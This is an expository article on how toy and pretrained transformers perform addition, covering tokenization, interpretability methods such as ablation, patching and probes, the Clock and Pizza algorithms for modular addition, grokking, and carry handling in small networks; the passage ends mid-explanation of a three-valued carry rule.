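# Arithmetic in toy transformers and in pretrained language models

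## How transformers add numbers and how researchers inspect them

Transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, can learn to add whole numbers from examples, without a built-in addition routine. Addition has become a standard test case in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what trained networks compute internally. It appeals to researchers partly because anyone can compute the correct answer to any sum and predict which sums will be hard, as Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) note in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*.

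A toy transformer is a small network trained from random weights on one narrow task, such as addition. A pretrained model learns from large amounts of general text that contains only occasional sums. Researchers have described some toy transformers almost completely, but they still lack a unified account of how pretrained models do arithmetic, according to *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026). People use the pretrained models, and a finding about a toy model helps explain those only if it also holds for them, which researchers need to check for each finding.

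### Carries and the order of the digits

To add 57 and 68 on paper, we start with the units. They sum to 7 + 8 = 15, so we write 5 and carry 1. The tens sum to 5 + 6 + 1 = 12, so we write 2 and carry 1, which becomes the first digit of 125. Besides its own digits, each column depends only on the carry from the column to its right, which we already know because we work from right to left.

A language model produces text from left to right, so when it adds 57 + 68 = 125, it outputs the hundreds digit first. That digit is easy because 5 + 6 is already 11, so the tens column produces a carry regardless of the units. The tens digit is harder because it would be 1 without a carry from the units column. The model therefore has to determine that 7 + 8 produces a carry before it outputs the tens digit, one step before it outputs the units digit.

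Some sums are harder because changing the last digit of the problem can change the first digit of the answer and its length. For example, 57 + 42 is 99, but 57 + 43 is 100. The tens digits sum to 9, so that column carries only if it receives a carry from the units. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) draws the same contrast with larger numbers. In 147 + 293, the tens column comes to 13 or 14, which carries either way, so looking one column ahead is enough to determine the leading 4. In 147 + 255, it comes to 9 or 10, so the units determine whether the answer starts with 3 or 4. Ten of the hundred possible digit pairs sum to 9, so this affects roughly one column in ten. Several such columns in a row produce a carry cascade, which is the hardest case for any left-to-right adder.

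One remedy is to write the answer's digits in reverse order (521 in place of 125). In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained networks of about 10.6 million parameters from scratch on sums with ordinary answers and on sums with reversed ones. The networks never reached 100% accuracy with ordinary answers, but they learned addition from far fewer examples with reversed answers, since each digit then depends only on its own column and a carry from columns already added. This is seldom an option for pretrained models, because people write numbers in the usual order.

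### One token or two

A model receives text as tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary. A program called the tokenizer splits the text and determines whether 57 is one token or two. Meta's Llama 3 has a token for every number of up to three digits, so it receives "57 + 68 =" as 57, +, 68, = and can give the answer 125 as a single token. Google's Gemma 2 splits numbers into digits, so it receives 5, 7, +, 6, 8, = and its answer takes three tokens. Both schemes are common. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) lists PaLM, the early Llama models and Qwen among the models that split numbers into digits, and newer Llama versions and OpenAI's open GPT models among those with multi-digit tokens.

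Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Modular Arithmetic* that the main difference is in the output. Llama 3 has to select 125 from about a thousand number tokens in one pass, so it must settle every digit and carry in that pass. Gemma 2 has to produce only the leading 1 on its first pass and can produce the 2 and the 5 in later passes. It therefore faces the full left-to-right problem, but in smaller pieces.

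The inputs pose different problems too. A model that splits numbers into digits cannot yet determine at the token 5 whether the 5 means five, fifty or five hundred, because it processes each position using only the text up to that point. A model with a token for 57 receives the whole number at once, but the token is an arbitrary vocabulary entry, so the model has to learn in training that 57 lies between 56 and 58 and that it ends in 7.

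Multi-digit tokens bring back the problem of order when numbers have more than three digits. Splitting 1234 from the left gives 123 and 4, which misaligns its digits with those of a three-digit number. Splitting from the right gives 1 and 234, which keeps them aligned. In *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse (2024) used commas to make GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 split numbers from the right, and their addition accuracy improved greatly.

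### The sum inside the network

Suppose the tokens are 57, +, 68 and =. The model first looks up a vector for each token, its embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. From there on every token position has a running vector, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and every layer takes its input from it and adds its output back. The final vector at a position is thus a plain sum:

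final vector = embedding + all attention outputs + all MLP outputs

The answer has to appear after the equals sign, where the stream starts out as the embedding of "=". That embedding is the same in every sum, so it contains no information about 57 or 68. Attention heads bring that information in from earlier positions. Each head scores how well the current position's query matches each position up to and including the current one, then turns the scores into weights that add up to one. It uses these weights to average the positions' vectors, applies a linear transformation, and adds the result to the stream. If nearly all the weight at "=" falls on 68, the head in effect copies part of what the model has stored about 68. Baeumel and colleagues found that in Llama 3 8B, information about the second number arrives at the last position in layer 15 and information about the first in layer 16.

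The other kind of component, the MLP or feed-forward layer, works on one position at a time, so it can combine the two numbers only once attention has brought them together. It consists of thousands of neurons. In the standard design a neuron compares the stream h with an input direction r, passes the result through a nonlinear function σ, and adds a multiple of its own output direction w:

neuron's contribution = σ(r · h + b) × w

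where b is a constant learned in training. Baeumel and colleagues show one neuron in layer 19 of Llama 3 8B whose activation follows the parity of the result: it responds to even results. It should respond to 57 + 67, then, and stay quiet for 57 + 68.

After the last layer, the model scores each vocabulary token by comparing the final vector with that token's direction. It then converts these scores, called logits, into probabilities. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so a token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is about 7.4 times as probable. Because the final vector is a sum of contributions from the model's components, each logit is also a sum, apart from a rescaling step. A researcher can therefore measure how much a single head or neuron raised the logit of 125 relative to that of 115, the answer that results from forgetting to carry from the units.

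### Ablation, patching, probes and circuits

Suppose one head seems to bring 68 to the equals sign. To ablate it, a researcher replaces its output with zeros, or with its average over many prompts, and runs the sum again. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for an activation. If 125 is no longer the top answer, the model relied on that output for this sum, but the test does not show what the output contained. Even if 125 remains the top answer, the head may have contributed, because other components sometimes compensate for its removal. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which this compensation made up about 70% of the missing effect.

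Activation patching is a more targeted intervention. The researcher runs "57 + 61 =", saves the activations, then runs "57 + 68 =" with one activation replaced by its saved counterpart. If the output shifts from 125 towards 118, that activation carries information that distinguishes 61 from 68. The method doesn't detect components that handle only what the prompts share, such as the plus sign or the 57.

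The direction of copying also matters. If the other prompt is 31 + 42, so that both numbers change, copying the activation that carries 57 into that run does not restore 125, because 68 is still missing. Copying the same head's activation from the run on 31 + 42 into the run on 57 + 68 does break the answer. The first experiment tests whether the activation is sufficient for the answer, and the second tests whether it is necessary. They give opposite results for the same head because a sum needs both operands. Patching can establish that an activation causes a difference between two chosen answers, but not which algorithm the model uses or what happens on prompts outside the test.

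A linear probe is a linear classifier that a researcher trains on vectors saved from a model, without changing the model's computation. It might be trained to read off the last digit of each number from 0 to 99. A linear classifier can usually fit any labels to a hundred vectors in a space of several thousand dimensions, so success on the training numbers is not evidence that the vectors encode the digit. The probe has to work on numbers left out of its training. It also has to beat a probe trained on random labels, a check that the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recommends. If the probe passes both tests, the information is present and easy to extract, but the model may not use it.

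Researchers combine these tools to find a circuit, the subset of components that carries out a task. They usually test a circuit by keeping it and ablating the rest of the model. In a toy model that adds five-digit numbers, Quirke and colleagues kept 48 of 152 components, counting each token position separately, and the model retained 94% of its original accuracy. It retained none when they kept random sets of the same size. The circuit's retained accuracy fell to 62% under a harsher ablation, which replaced the other components' activations with activations from other sums, so the result depends on the ablation method. Barez and colleagues estimate that circuits typically explain 60 to 80% of the variance in a behaviour.

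A circuit that passes the test is sufficient on the inputs tried, but it may not be the only one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each on a simple logical function and enumerated the possible explanations. Many different circuits reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, and more than one algorithm fitted its internal states. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven of the choices an analyst makes and also obtained circuits that were not interchangeable. So when two teams give different accounts of addition in the same pretrained model, both may be correct.

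### Numbers as remainders and angles

A network can represent a number by its remainders as well as by its digits. Dividing 57 by 2, 5 and 10 leaves remainders of 1, 2 and 7. For 68, the remainders are 0, 3 and 8. Adding them pairwise and wrapping around where necessary gives 1, 0 and 5, which are the remainders of 125. This requires no carrying between digit columns. However, these remainders determine only the answer's last digit, not its size, since 25, 125 and 985 all share them.

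Remainders repeat as you count up, so they can be placed on a circle. For a period T, the number a becomes the point (cos 2πa/T, sin 2πa/T). *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) uses a formula of this form for the number embeddings in toy models of modular addition. Researchers call such a component a Fourier feature, or a periodic feature. With period 10, the number 57 sits at 252 degrees and 68 at 288. The angles add up to 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180, and 180 degrees is the position of 5, the last digit of 57 + 68 = 125. Adding a number therefore amounts to rotating around the circle, which is the idea behind the Clock algorithm found in some toy models.

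Longer periods encode more information about the sum. With period 100, the angles for 57 and 68 are 205.2 and 244.8 degrees. They add up to a full turn plus 90 degrees, which is the position of 25, so the result gives the last two digits of 125 with the carry between them included. But neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart, compared with 36 degrees for period 10, so a small error in the angle gives the wrong answer. A network that combines several periods can get the rough location from the long ones and the exact digit from the short ones, but it still needs some measure of overall size to tell 125 from 25.

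### Four kinds of agreement

A toy model and a pretrained model could agree in how they represent numbers, the algorithm they apply, the components that run it, or the errors they make. Comparing these separately is useful because models that agree on one may differ on the others.

Representations are the easiest kind of evidence to over-interpret. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) compared toy networks of similar structure that all learned addition with wraparound. Some combined angles as described above, while others used a different procedure on the same kind of circle. Circles in a pretrained model are therefore weak evidence about how it adds.

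Models can also implement the same algorithm with different components. Quirke and colleagues found the same set of sub-tasks in all 27 of their accurate addition and mixed addition-subtraction models, but different heads performed them in different models, and the amount of duplication also varied. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) makes the formal point that a description of the algorithm does not determine the circuit. If two toy models trained on the same task can differ in this way, there is little reason to expect a head-for-head match between a toy model and a model of 32 layers or more. It is more realistic to compare roles, for example by checking whether attention moves the operands and MLPs combine them in both models.

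Researchers can learn something about how a model adds from its wrong answers, without access to its internals. An early one-layer toy model that Quirke and colleagues discuss answered 555 + 446 with 0901 instead of 1001. It correctly carried from the units to the tens, which raised the tens sum from 9 to 10, but it didn't then carry from the tens to the hundreds. A rule that determines each carry from only the two digits one column to the right would produce this error. A pretrained model that makes the same mistake may be following the same rule, but any mechanism that loses the second carry would also give 0901, and researchers can distinguish between them only by intervening inside the model.

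## Modular addition in one-layer transformers

Modular addition is addition with wraparound, and it has no carries between digits. With a modulus of 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112, and 113 is subtracted from any larger sum, so 57 + 68 = 125 becomes 12. Each number, including the answer, is one token. The task is small enough for researchers to test a network on every possible input.

### Late generalization

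Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on inputs of three tokens: a, b and an equals sign. The model has a 128-dimensional residual stream, four attention heads and an MLP of 512 ReLU neurons, which replace negative values with zero and leave positive ones unchanged. The researchers trained it on 30% (about 3,800) of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of a and b, and tested it on the rest. They also used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, so a weight stays large only if it keeps reducing the training loss.

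The network soon answered every training pair correctly but did badly on pairs it had not seen. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on those pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late, sudden generalization grokking.

Once Nanda and colleagues had worked out the final algorithm, they could measure how much of it was in place at earlier points in training. One measure keeps only the parts of the logits that belong to the algorithm and tests how well the network does with them. The other removes those parts and tests how well the network still does on its training pairs. The two measures divide training into three phases:

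- **Memorization** (up to about pass 1,400). The network fits the training pairs, and removing the parts that belong to the later algorithm makes no difference.
- **Circuit formation** (1,400 to 9,400). Removing those parts does more and more damage, so the network is coming to rely on the algorithm. Its ordinary training and test losses barely move.
- **Cleanup** (9,400 to 14,000). Weight decay removes what is left of the memorized solution, and the test loss suddenly drops.

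The sudden improvement therefore comes after the network has built the algorithm, when the memorized answers stop interfering with it.

Grokking also depends on regularization and the amount of training data. Without weight decay or another form of regularization, the networks never generalized. When trained on 60% of the pairs or more, they generalized immediately, and with 10% or 20% they still had not generalized after 40,000 passes. On ordinary five-digit addition, Nanda and colleagues saw grokking when they trained on 700 fixed sums but not when they generated new sums at every step. This is one reason to expect more gradual learning in pretraining, where little text repeats.

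*Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (Kumar and Sankaranarayanan, 2026) shows that a network can keep learning while its training loss stays nearly flat. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan trained 20 networks with one hidden layer on addition modulo 31 and chose in advance which stretch of training to examine. Over that stretch, every network got all its training pairs right and its training loss varied by less than 8%, yet accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to above 90%. They also fitted a separate output layer to the hidden features, using only training pairs. It reached 90% accuracy on unseen pairs more than 3,000 updates before the network's own output layer did, so the features were good enough well before the network made full use of them. Their optimizer takes steps of fixed length however small the gradient is, so ordinary optimizers may show the effect to a different degree.

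### The Clock algorithm

The algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found has three steps. First, the embedding represents each number a by the Fourier features cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and the whole number k is the frequency. At frequency 1, the numbers from 0 to 112 go once around a circle in order. At frequency 14, each number lies 44.6 degrees beyond the previous one, and the numbers go around the circle 14 times before returning to the start. The network used the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

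At frequency 14, ignoring full turns, 57 is at 22.3 degrees and 68 is at 152.9 degrees. The two angles add up to 175.2 degrees, the angle for 12.

The network stores sines and cosines, though, and adding those does not add the angles. The second step therefore needs products:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

For 57 and 68 at frequency 14, the first line gives 0.925 × (−0.890) − 0.379 × 0.455, or about −1.00. The second gives 0.379 × (−0.890) + 0.925 × 0.455, or about 0.08. These are the coordinates of the point at 175.2 degrees.

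Two of the four attention heads compute some of the required products and the MLP computes the rest, although a transformer has no component dedicated to multiplication. An attention head multiplies the vectors it reads by its attention weights. In these two heads, the weights vary with a and b as a wave of one frequency, and the vectors contain a wave of the same frequency, so the output contains products of the two waves. The other two heads mainly strengthen the embeddings. For 433 of the MLP's 512 neurons, a formula built from sines, cosines and their products at a single frequency explains more than 85% of the variation in the neuron's activation.

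In the third step, the network scores every candidate answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The MLP has already computed the factors that contain a + b. The factors cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed for each candidate c, so the network can store them in its output weights, and this step is only a weighted sum. The logit of c is approximately a weighted sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over the five frequencies. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c = a + b, which is 12 in this example.

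### Why the network needs several frequencies

At frequency 1, the correct answer to 57 + 68 mod 113, which is 12, scores 1. Its neighbours 11 and 13 score cos(2π/113), which is only about 0.0015 lower. If these scores were logits, 12 would be just 0.15% more probable than 11.

A higher frequency alone does not help. Because 113 is prime, every frequency places the numbers on the same 113 points in a different order, so some wrong answer is always one place away from the right one. At frequency 14, these are the answers that differ from it by 8, since 8 × 14 = 112 is one short of 113. The candidates 4 and 20 therefore score 0.9985, compared with 1 for the correct answer, 12. Turning that gap of 0.0015 into a logit difference of 2 would require multiplying it by about 1,300, and weight decay penalizes weights that large.

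Adding the cosines from several frequencies works much better than using one frequency, because a wrong answer close to the right one on one circle is usually far from it on another. The table gives the cosines for four candidate answers to 57 + 68, with equal weight on each frequency.

| Candidate | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
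| 13 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 20 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 28 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

Frequency 14 barely separates 20 from 12, but frequency 35 rules 20 out. The highest-scoring wrong answers are 28 and 109, which lie equally far from 12 on opposite sides. Both score well on three circles but still end up 2.4 below the right answer, a gap about 1,500 times as large as the one from a single frequency.

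### Ablating the Clock

If the network works this way, it should need only the five frequencies. Nanda and colleagues tested this by removing each frequency from the logits in turn. The loss rose sharply when they removed any of the five, but did not rise when they removed any other. When they removed everything except the five, the loss fell by 70%.

The output weights respond almost entirely to ten directions in the MLP's activations, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Keeping only those directions halved the loss. Removing them raised it from about 0.0000002 to 5.27, worse than the 4.7 that a network would get by treating all 113 answers as equally likely. For the 433 neurons that formulas described well, replacing the activations with the formulas' values raised the loss by 3% and left accuracy unchanged.

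The improvements are tiny in absolute terms, since the loss was already close to zero, but they support the Clock account. If the network depended on something the account leaves out, removing it should have increased the loss. The account is less complete for the MLP, because it describes what the neurons compute but not how a layer of ReLUs produces products of sines and cosines.

Four more networks with the same design but different random starting weights also learned the Clock. Each used three or four frequencies, which varied between networks. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31.

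### The Pizza algorithm

*The Clock and the Pizza* studies networks that add modulo 59. Some have ordinary attention, and others have constant attention, which gives every token the same fixed weight. Constant attention cannot multiply one number's embedding by a wave that depends on the other, but the networks that have it still reached perfect accuracy by using the alternative procedure on the circle, called the Pizza algorithm.

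It starts from the average of the two embeddings, which equals

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

In the running example, 57 and 68 modulo 113 lie at 22.3 and 152.9 degrees at frequency 14. Their average points halfway between them, at 87.6 degrees, which is half the answer's angle of 175.2 degrees. The average has length cos(65.3°), or 0.42, because the two points are far apart and partly cancel.

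The network now has to double the angle. Doubling also removes an ambiguity. Two pairs with the same sum can have averages on opposite sides of the centre, 180 degrees apart, but after doubling they differ by a full turn and point the same way. Before doubling, the averages that belong to one answer lie along a line through the centre, and the region nearest to that line consists of two opposite slices, hence the name. Absolute values are enough for the doubling, since |cos t| − |sin t| is approximately cos 2t, and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value. The resulting logit at each frequency is

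|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The second factor is the same as in the Clock. The first depends on the distance between the two inputs and approaches zero as they near opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 and 7 average to the centre, and so do 2 and 8, so the average doesn't distinguish a sum of 8 from a sum of 10. Using several circles again reduces the problem, because two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When the researchers reduced a Pizza network to one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and with three circles it was 91.4%. A Clock network kept 100% accuracy with three.

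*The Clock and the Pizza* gives two measures for telling the algorithms apart. The first, gradient symmetricity, is the cosine similarity between the gradients of a logit with respect to the two input embeddings, averaged over many cases. In a Pizza network only the sum of the embeddings matters, so a small change to either has the same effect and the similarity is close to 1. In a Clock network the effect of changing one embedding depends on the other, so the similarity is lower. The example Pizza network scored 99.4% and the example Clock network scored 33.4%.

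The second measure, distance irrelevance, shows how much the correct answer's logit varies among input pairs with the same difference a − b. It is the logit's standard deviation within each such group, averaged over the groups and divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. A low value means that the logit depends largely on the distance between the inputs, as the Pizza formula predicts. The Pizza example scored 0.17 and the Clock example 0.85.

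To find out what determines which algorithm a network learns, the researchers trained one-layer networks on the same task and data, varying only the mix of constant and ordinary attention. Networks with mostly constant attention learned the Pizza algorithm, and those with mostly ordinary attention learned the Clock. The switch was fairly sharp, and wider networks needed a larger share of ordinary attention to learn the Clock.

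### Numerical integration in the MLP

*The Clock and the Pizza* relied largely on running the MLP on every input to establish that it doubles the angle. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) explained how the MLP does this. They trained networks with constant attention on addition modulo 59 and compared each neuron's input weights with its output weights. Most neurons worked at a single frequency. Each responded most strongly at an angle φ, called its phase, and the phase of its output weights was almost exactly 2φ. Within each frequency, the neurons' phases were spread roughly evenly around the circle.

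This pattern matches a known way of approximating an integral. Leaving out the distance factor, a neuron with phase φ contributes

ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] × cos(wc + 2φ)

to the logit of c. If there were infinitely many neurons, one for every φ from −π to π, their total would be an integral with the exact value ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)), which is the term that the logit needs. A real network has a limited number of neurons at each frequency. Each one acts as a rectangle under the curve, with its weights setting the width, and the sum of the rectangles approximates the area.

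In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the sum differed from the integral by 3 to 5%, depending on the frequency. They also used the weights to derive an upper limit on the error without running the network on every input. That limit was 48 to 70%, so it guarantees only a rough approximation and does not explain why the actual error is so small. In 100 of 151 networks with different starting weights, every neuron had the same main frequency at its input and output. For 82% of the frequencies in those 100 networks, the approximation errors were all below 10%.

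The same work complicates the distinction between the two algorithms. These networks have constant attention and carry out the Pizza procedure, yet the Clock formula fitted their logits better, with an R² of 0.98 against 0.86 for the Pizza formula. Yip and colleagues traced this to a weaker second component in most neurons, at twice the main frequency. It favours the right answer exactly where the main component fails, when the inputs are nearly opposite. *The Clock and the Pizza* also reports such companion circles, but treats them as unimportant because the three main circles gave 99.7% accuracy without them. Both findings can hold because a component can change the logits considerably without changing which answer has the highest logit. A good fit to the Clock formula is therefore weak evidence that a network uses the Clock.

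### Do different networks learn the same algorithm?

Interpretability researchers call this question universality, and it bears on how far findings about toy models apply to larger ones. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) studies it using a family of related tasks, in which a network learns to combine two elements of a group. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them and a way to undo each combination. The numbers used in modular addition form a group under that operation. The 120 ways to rearrange five objects form another, where combining two rearrangements means carrying out one after the other.

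"A Toy Model of Universality" proposed one algorithm for computing group operations, including modular addition. The network represents a and b as matrices, multiplies them, and compares the product with the matrix for each candidate answer c. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the comparison gives 2 cos(w(a + b − c)), so the Clock algorithm is a special case. A group usually has several suitable sets of matrices, called representations. In modular addition, these correspond to the different frequencies w.

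Chughtai and colleagues trained MLPs and transformers on seven groups, including addition modulo 113, with four random starts for each. They concluded that every network used this algorithm. In one MLP trained on the permutations of five objects, removing the main representation's product term from the hidden layer raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55, while removing the separate terms for a and b had no effect. However, the number and choice of representations varied between random starts. Simpler representations were more common, but simplicity did not fully determine which ones a network learned. The researchers took this as evidence for weak universality, in which networks share general principles, and against strong universality, in which they share specific features and circuits.

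The Pizza algorithm, published later the same year, seems to count against even the weak form, but how much depends on how closely one describes the algorithm. The general scheme requires the network to combine a and b but leaves open how it multiplies. A Pizza network also computes cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), scaled by the distance factor, and the correction that Yip and colleagues found removes much of that factor from the logits. At this level of description, the Clock and the Pizza are two implementations of one scheme. But their individual operations differ, as the gradients show, so someone who knew only the Clock would predict the wrong effect from changing one embedding.

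Networks without circular embeddings would be a more serious exception. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, only 34% of the one-layer transformers had circular embeddings, as did 6 to 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve. However, an embedding counted as circular only if its main components matched pure waves almost perfectly, and the researchers did not work out what the other networks compute. In five two-layer transformers that Nanda and colleagues had trained on modular addition, sums of a few cosines explained 84 to 92% of the variance in the logits. So a network may still use periodic features even if it is less regular than the Clock. None of these experiments included pretrained language models, for which other researchers have since proposed a version of the Clock.

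### How initialization selects frequencies

If the data do not determine the frequencies, the random starting weights are the obvious candidate. Chughtai and colleagues suggested that a network's features might be predictable from those weights before training. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, worked out how the starting weights determine the frequencies in a simpler network, without attention, that adds modulo 23.

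Before training, each neuron's weights contain a random mixture of all 11 frequencies. Each frequency has a strength and a phase in the neuron's input weights, and another strength and phase in its output weights. During training, a frequency grows fastest when its output phase is close to twice its input phase, the same relation that Yip and colleagues found in trained networks. Training also pulls the phases towards that relation. Stronger frequencies grow faster, so a small initial lead becomes a large one, and the frequency that starts with the best combination of strength and phase alignment comes to dominate the neuron. He and colleagues compare this to a lottery in which the initial weights are the tickets, and they proved the result for small initial weights and a simplified activation function.

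They also tested which property of ReLU the trained network depends on by replacing it with other functions, without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with the absolute value or the square. It fell to about 4% with the identity or the cube, which is no better than guessing randomly among 23 possible answers. The absolute value and the square give the same output for x and −x, as does the part of ReLU that doubles an angle.

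The lottery explains how a single neuron gets its frequency, but it only partly explains what happens in the transformers. In the network with 23 numbers, each of the 11 frequencies remained in at least one of the 512 neurons. The transformer of Nanda and colleagues also had 512 neurons but kept only 5 of 56 frequencies. Competition inside separate neurons does not account for this, so something must also favour a small set of frequencies across the whole network.

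### Modular addition as part of a larger task

The networks described so far only combine two given inputs. In a realistic problem, the model may first have to find the numbers. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) gave a two-layer transformer sequences that assign values to letters and end with a sum to compute modulo 59. For example, "c = 1, b = 17, a = 42" might be followed by b + 19, whose answer is 36. Either operand could be a number or a letter. The researchers withheld about 30% of all number pairs from training in every form, so if 1 + 3 was excluded, so was c + 3 after c = 1.

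The network correctly answered 99.4% of the pairs withheld for testing and 99.6% of questions with letters in positions where they had never appeared in training. Exoo and colleagues inspected one trained network and found that attention handles the lookup. In the first layer, each assigned number receives information about the letter before it, and the equals sign receives information about the question's two operands. In the second layer, the equals sign uses this information to attend to the matching assigned numbers and copies them to its own position.

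The MLP's input is nearly the same for b + 19 as for 17 + 19. In both cases it is close to the sum of one vector for 17 and one for 19, as in the constant-attention networks. The MLP's neurons respond to waves of a single frequency in each operand. When the researchers isolated this part of the network and fed it the vectors for each pair of numbers directly, without the attention patterns that normally select them, it got 99.94% of pairs right. The network thus uses the same circuit for modular addition whether the numbers come from the question or from an earlier assignment.

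The order of learning fits this division. The network learned to add two plain numbers in the first 5,000 training steps. Accuracy on questions with letters then jumped within about 100 steps, as the attention layers began to route the assigned values to an MLP that could already add them. The last errors, between steps 14,500 and 16,000, came from the lookup for one letter in a position that the training data had excluded.

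## Multi-digit addition with carries in small transformers

Ordinary addition involves carries, unlike modular addition. A network that writes the highest digit first has to determine each carry before it writes the column that the carry comes from.

A one-layer transformer can learn to add five-digit numbers with about 99% accuracy, but it fails on carry cascades. A two-layer transformer can make fewer than ten errors in a million sums. The two networks differ mainly in how they treat a column whose digits sum to 9.

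### One stream of work per digit

Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer with three attention heads to add five-digit numbers. Each digit is one token. Shorter numbers are padded with leading zeros, so 555 + 446 becomes 00555 + 00446, and the answer is 001001. Training covered about 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible questions, too few for memorization to explain the network's accuracy.

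The network learned the six answer digits largely independently, with the loss for each digit falling along its own curve. It learned the first digit, which is always 0 or 1, much faster than the others. In the middle columns, the loss fell earlier on digits that need no carry than on digits that do. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) also reports that transformers learn addition from the highest digit down, the reverse of the order people use on paper. The units digit, which never needs a carry, was an exception in the one-layer model because the network learned it quickly too.

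The trained network also computes the digits independently. It does all its useful computation from the equals sign onwards, working out one answer digit at each of six positions. When Quirke and Barez ablated the heads at one of these positions, most of the errors affected a single digit of the answer.

At each position, the three heads attend to three neighbouring columns. To produce the thousands digit, for example, one head attends to the two thousands digits, another to the hundreds and the last to the tens. Two sub-tasks make up most of the work. If a and b are the two digits in column n, counting the units as column 0, these are:

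- the digit sum, SAₙ = (a + b) mod 10
- the simple carry, SCₙ = 1 if a + b is 10 or more, and 0 otherwise

The answer digit in column n is the column's digit sum plus the simple carry from the column to its right, again modulo 10:

Aₙ = (SAₙ + SCₙ₋₁) mod 10

Ablating single heads supports this division of labour. Removing the head that computes the digit sum raised the loss on sums that need no carries from 0.05 to 3.7, while removing either of the other two heads raised it only to 0.08. Quirke and Barez suggest that the MLP combines the heads' outputs like a lookup table with an entry for every combination, but they did not test this.

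A second network used the same sub-tasks and had the same weakness on cascades, even though it was trained with a different random initialization, a different optimizer and an answer format that begins with a plus sign.

### How the one-layer model loses a carry

In 555 + 446, the digit sums are 9, 9 and 1. Only the units column reaches 10, so the simple carries are 0 for the hundreds, 0 for the tens and 1 for the units. The formula then gives:

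- units: 1
- tens: 9 + 1 = 10, so 0
- hundreds: 9 + 0 = 9
- thousands: 0, because the hundreds column has no simple carry

The result is 0901, which is the wrong answer that Quirke and colleagues report for the one-layer model.

The network must do more than these two sub-tasks, which on their own fail whenever a column that sums to 9 receives a carry. This happens in about 17% of random five-digit sums, but the network gets only about 1% wrong. Quirke and Barez describe a third sub-task, which detects that a column sums to exactly 9 and passes on a carry from the column to its right. This handles 45 + 55, where the carry passes through one such column, but not 445 + 555, where it passes through two.

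A network with all three sub-tasks would get about 1.35% of random five-digit sums wrong. Quirke and colleagues later counted 12,621 errors per million, or 1.26%, for a one-layer model, which is close to that estimate. But the answer 0901 does not fit a network with all three sub-tasks, because the third would correct the hundreds digit and give 0001. The third sub-task probably works only some of the time. Quirke and Barez describe it as partially implemented, and the loss on sums that need it fluctuated much more during training than the loss on other sums.

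Longer cascades are difficult for this network because it has only one layer and three heads. With one layer, attention can read the token embeddings but not results computed at other positions, so the network has to work out each answer digit in one step from the original digits. The three heads cover three columns at a time, but a cascade can run through all five.

Quirke and colleagues tried several fixes that kept the single layer. They trained on more cascades, used four or five heads, and lengthened the question so that the network had more steps before the first answer digit. None of these reduced the loss, although the extra cascades sped up training. Using two layers with two heads each did not help much either. The smallest network that greatly reduced the loss had two layers with three heads each.

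### A carry with three values

With two layers, a network can compute something about each column in the first layer and combine the results from several columns in the second. Quirke and colleagues first assumed that their two-layer networks used the same sub-tasks as the one-layer model, only more accurately. That hypothesis failed their tests, and so did the next one. The account that passed replaces the simple carry with one that has three possible values:

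- STₙ = 1 if the two digits sum to 10 or more, so the column certainly carries
- STₙ = 0 if they sum to 8 or less, so it certainly does not
- STₙ = U, for uncertain, if they sum to 9, so it carries only if it receives a carry

A rule called TriAdd settles the uncertain cases. It takes the value of a column and the value from the column to its right, and uses the second only if the first is uncertain:

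TriAdd(x, y) = x if x is 0 or 1, and y if x is U

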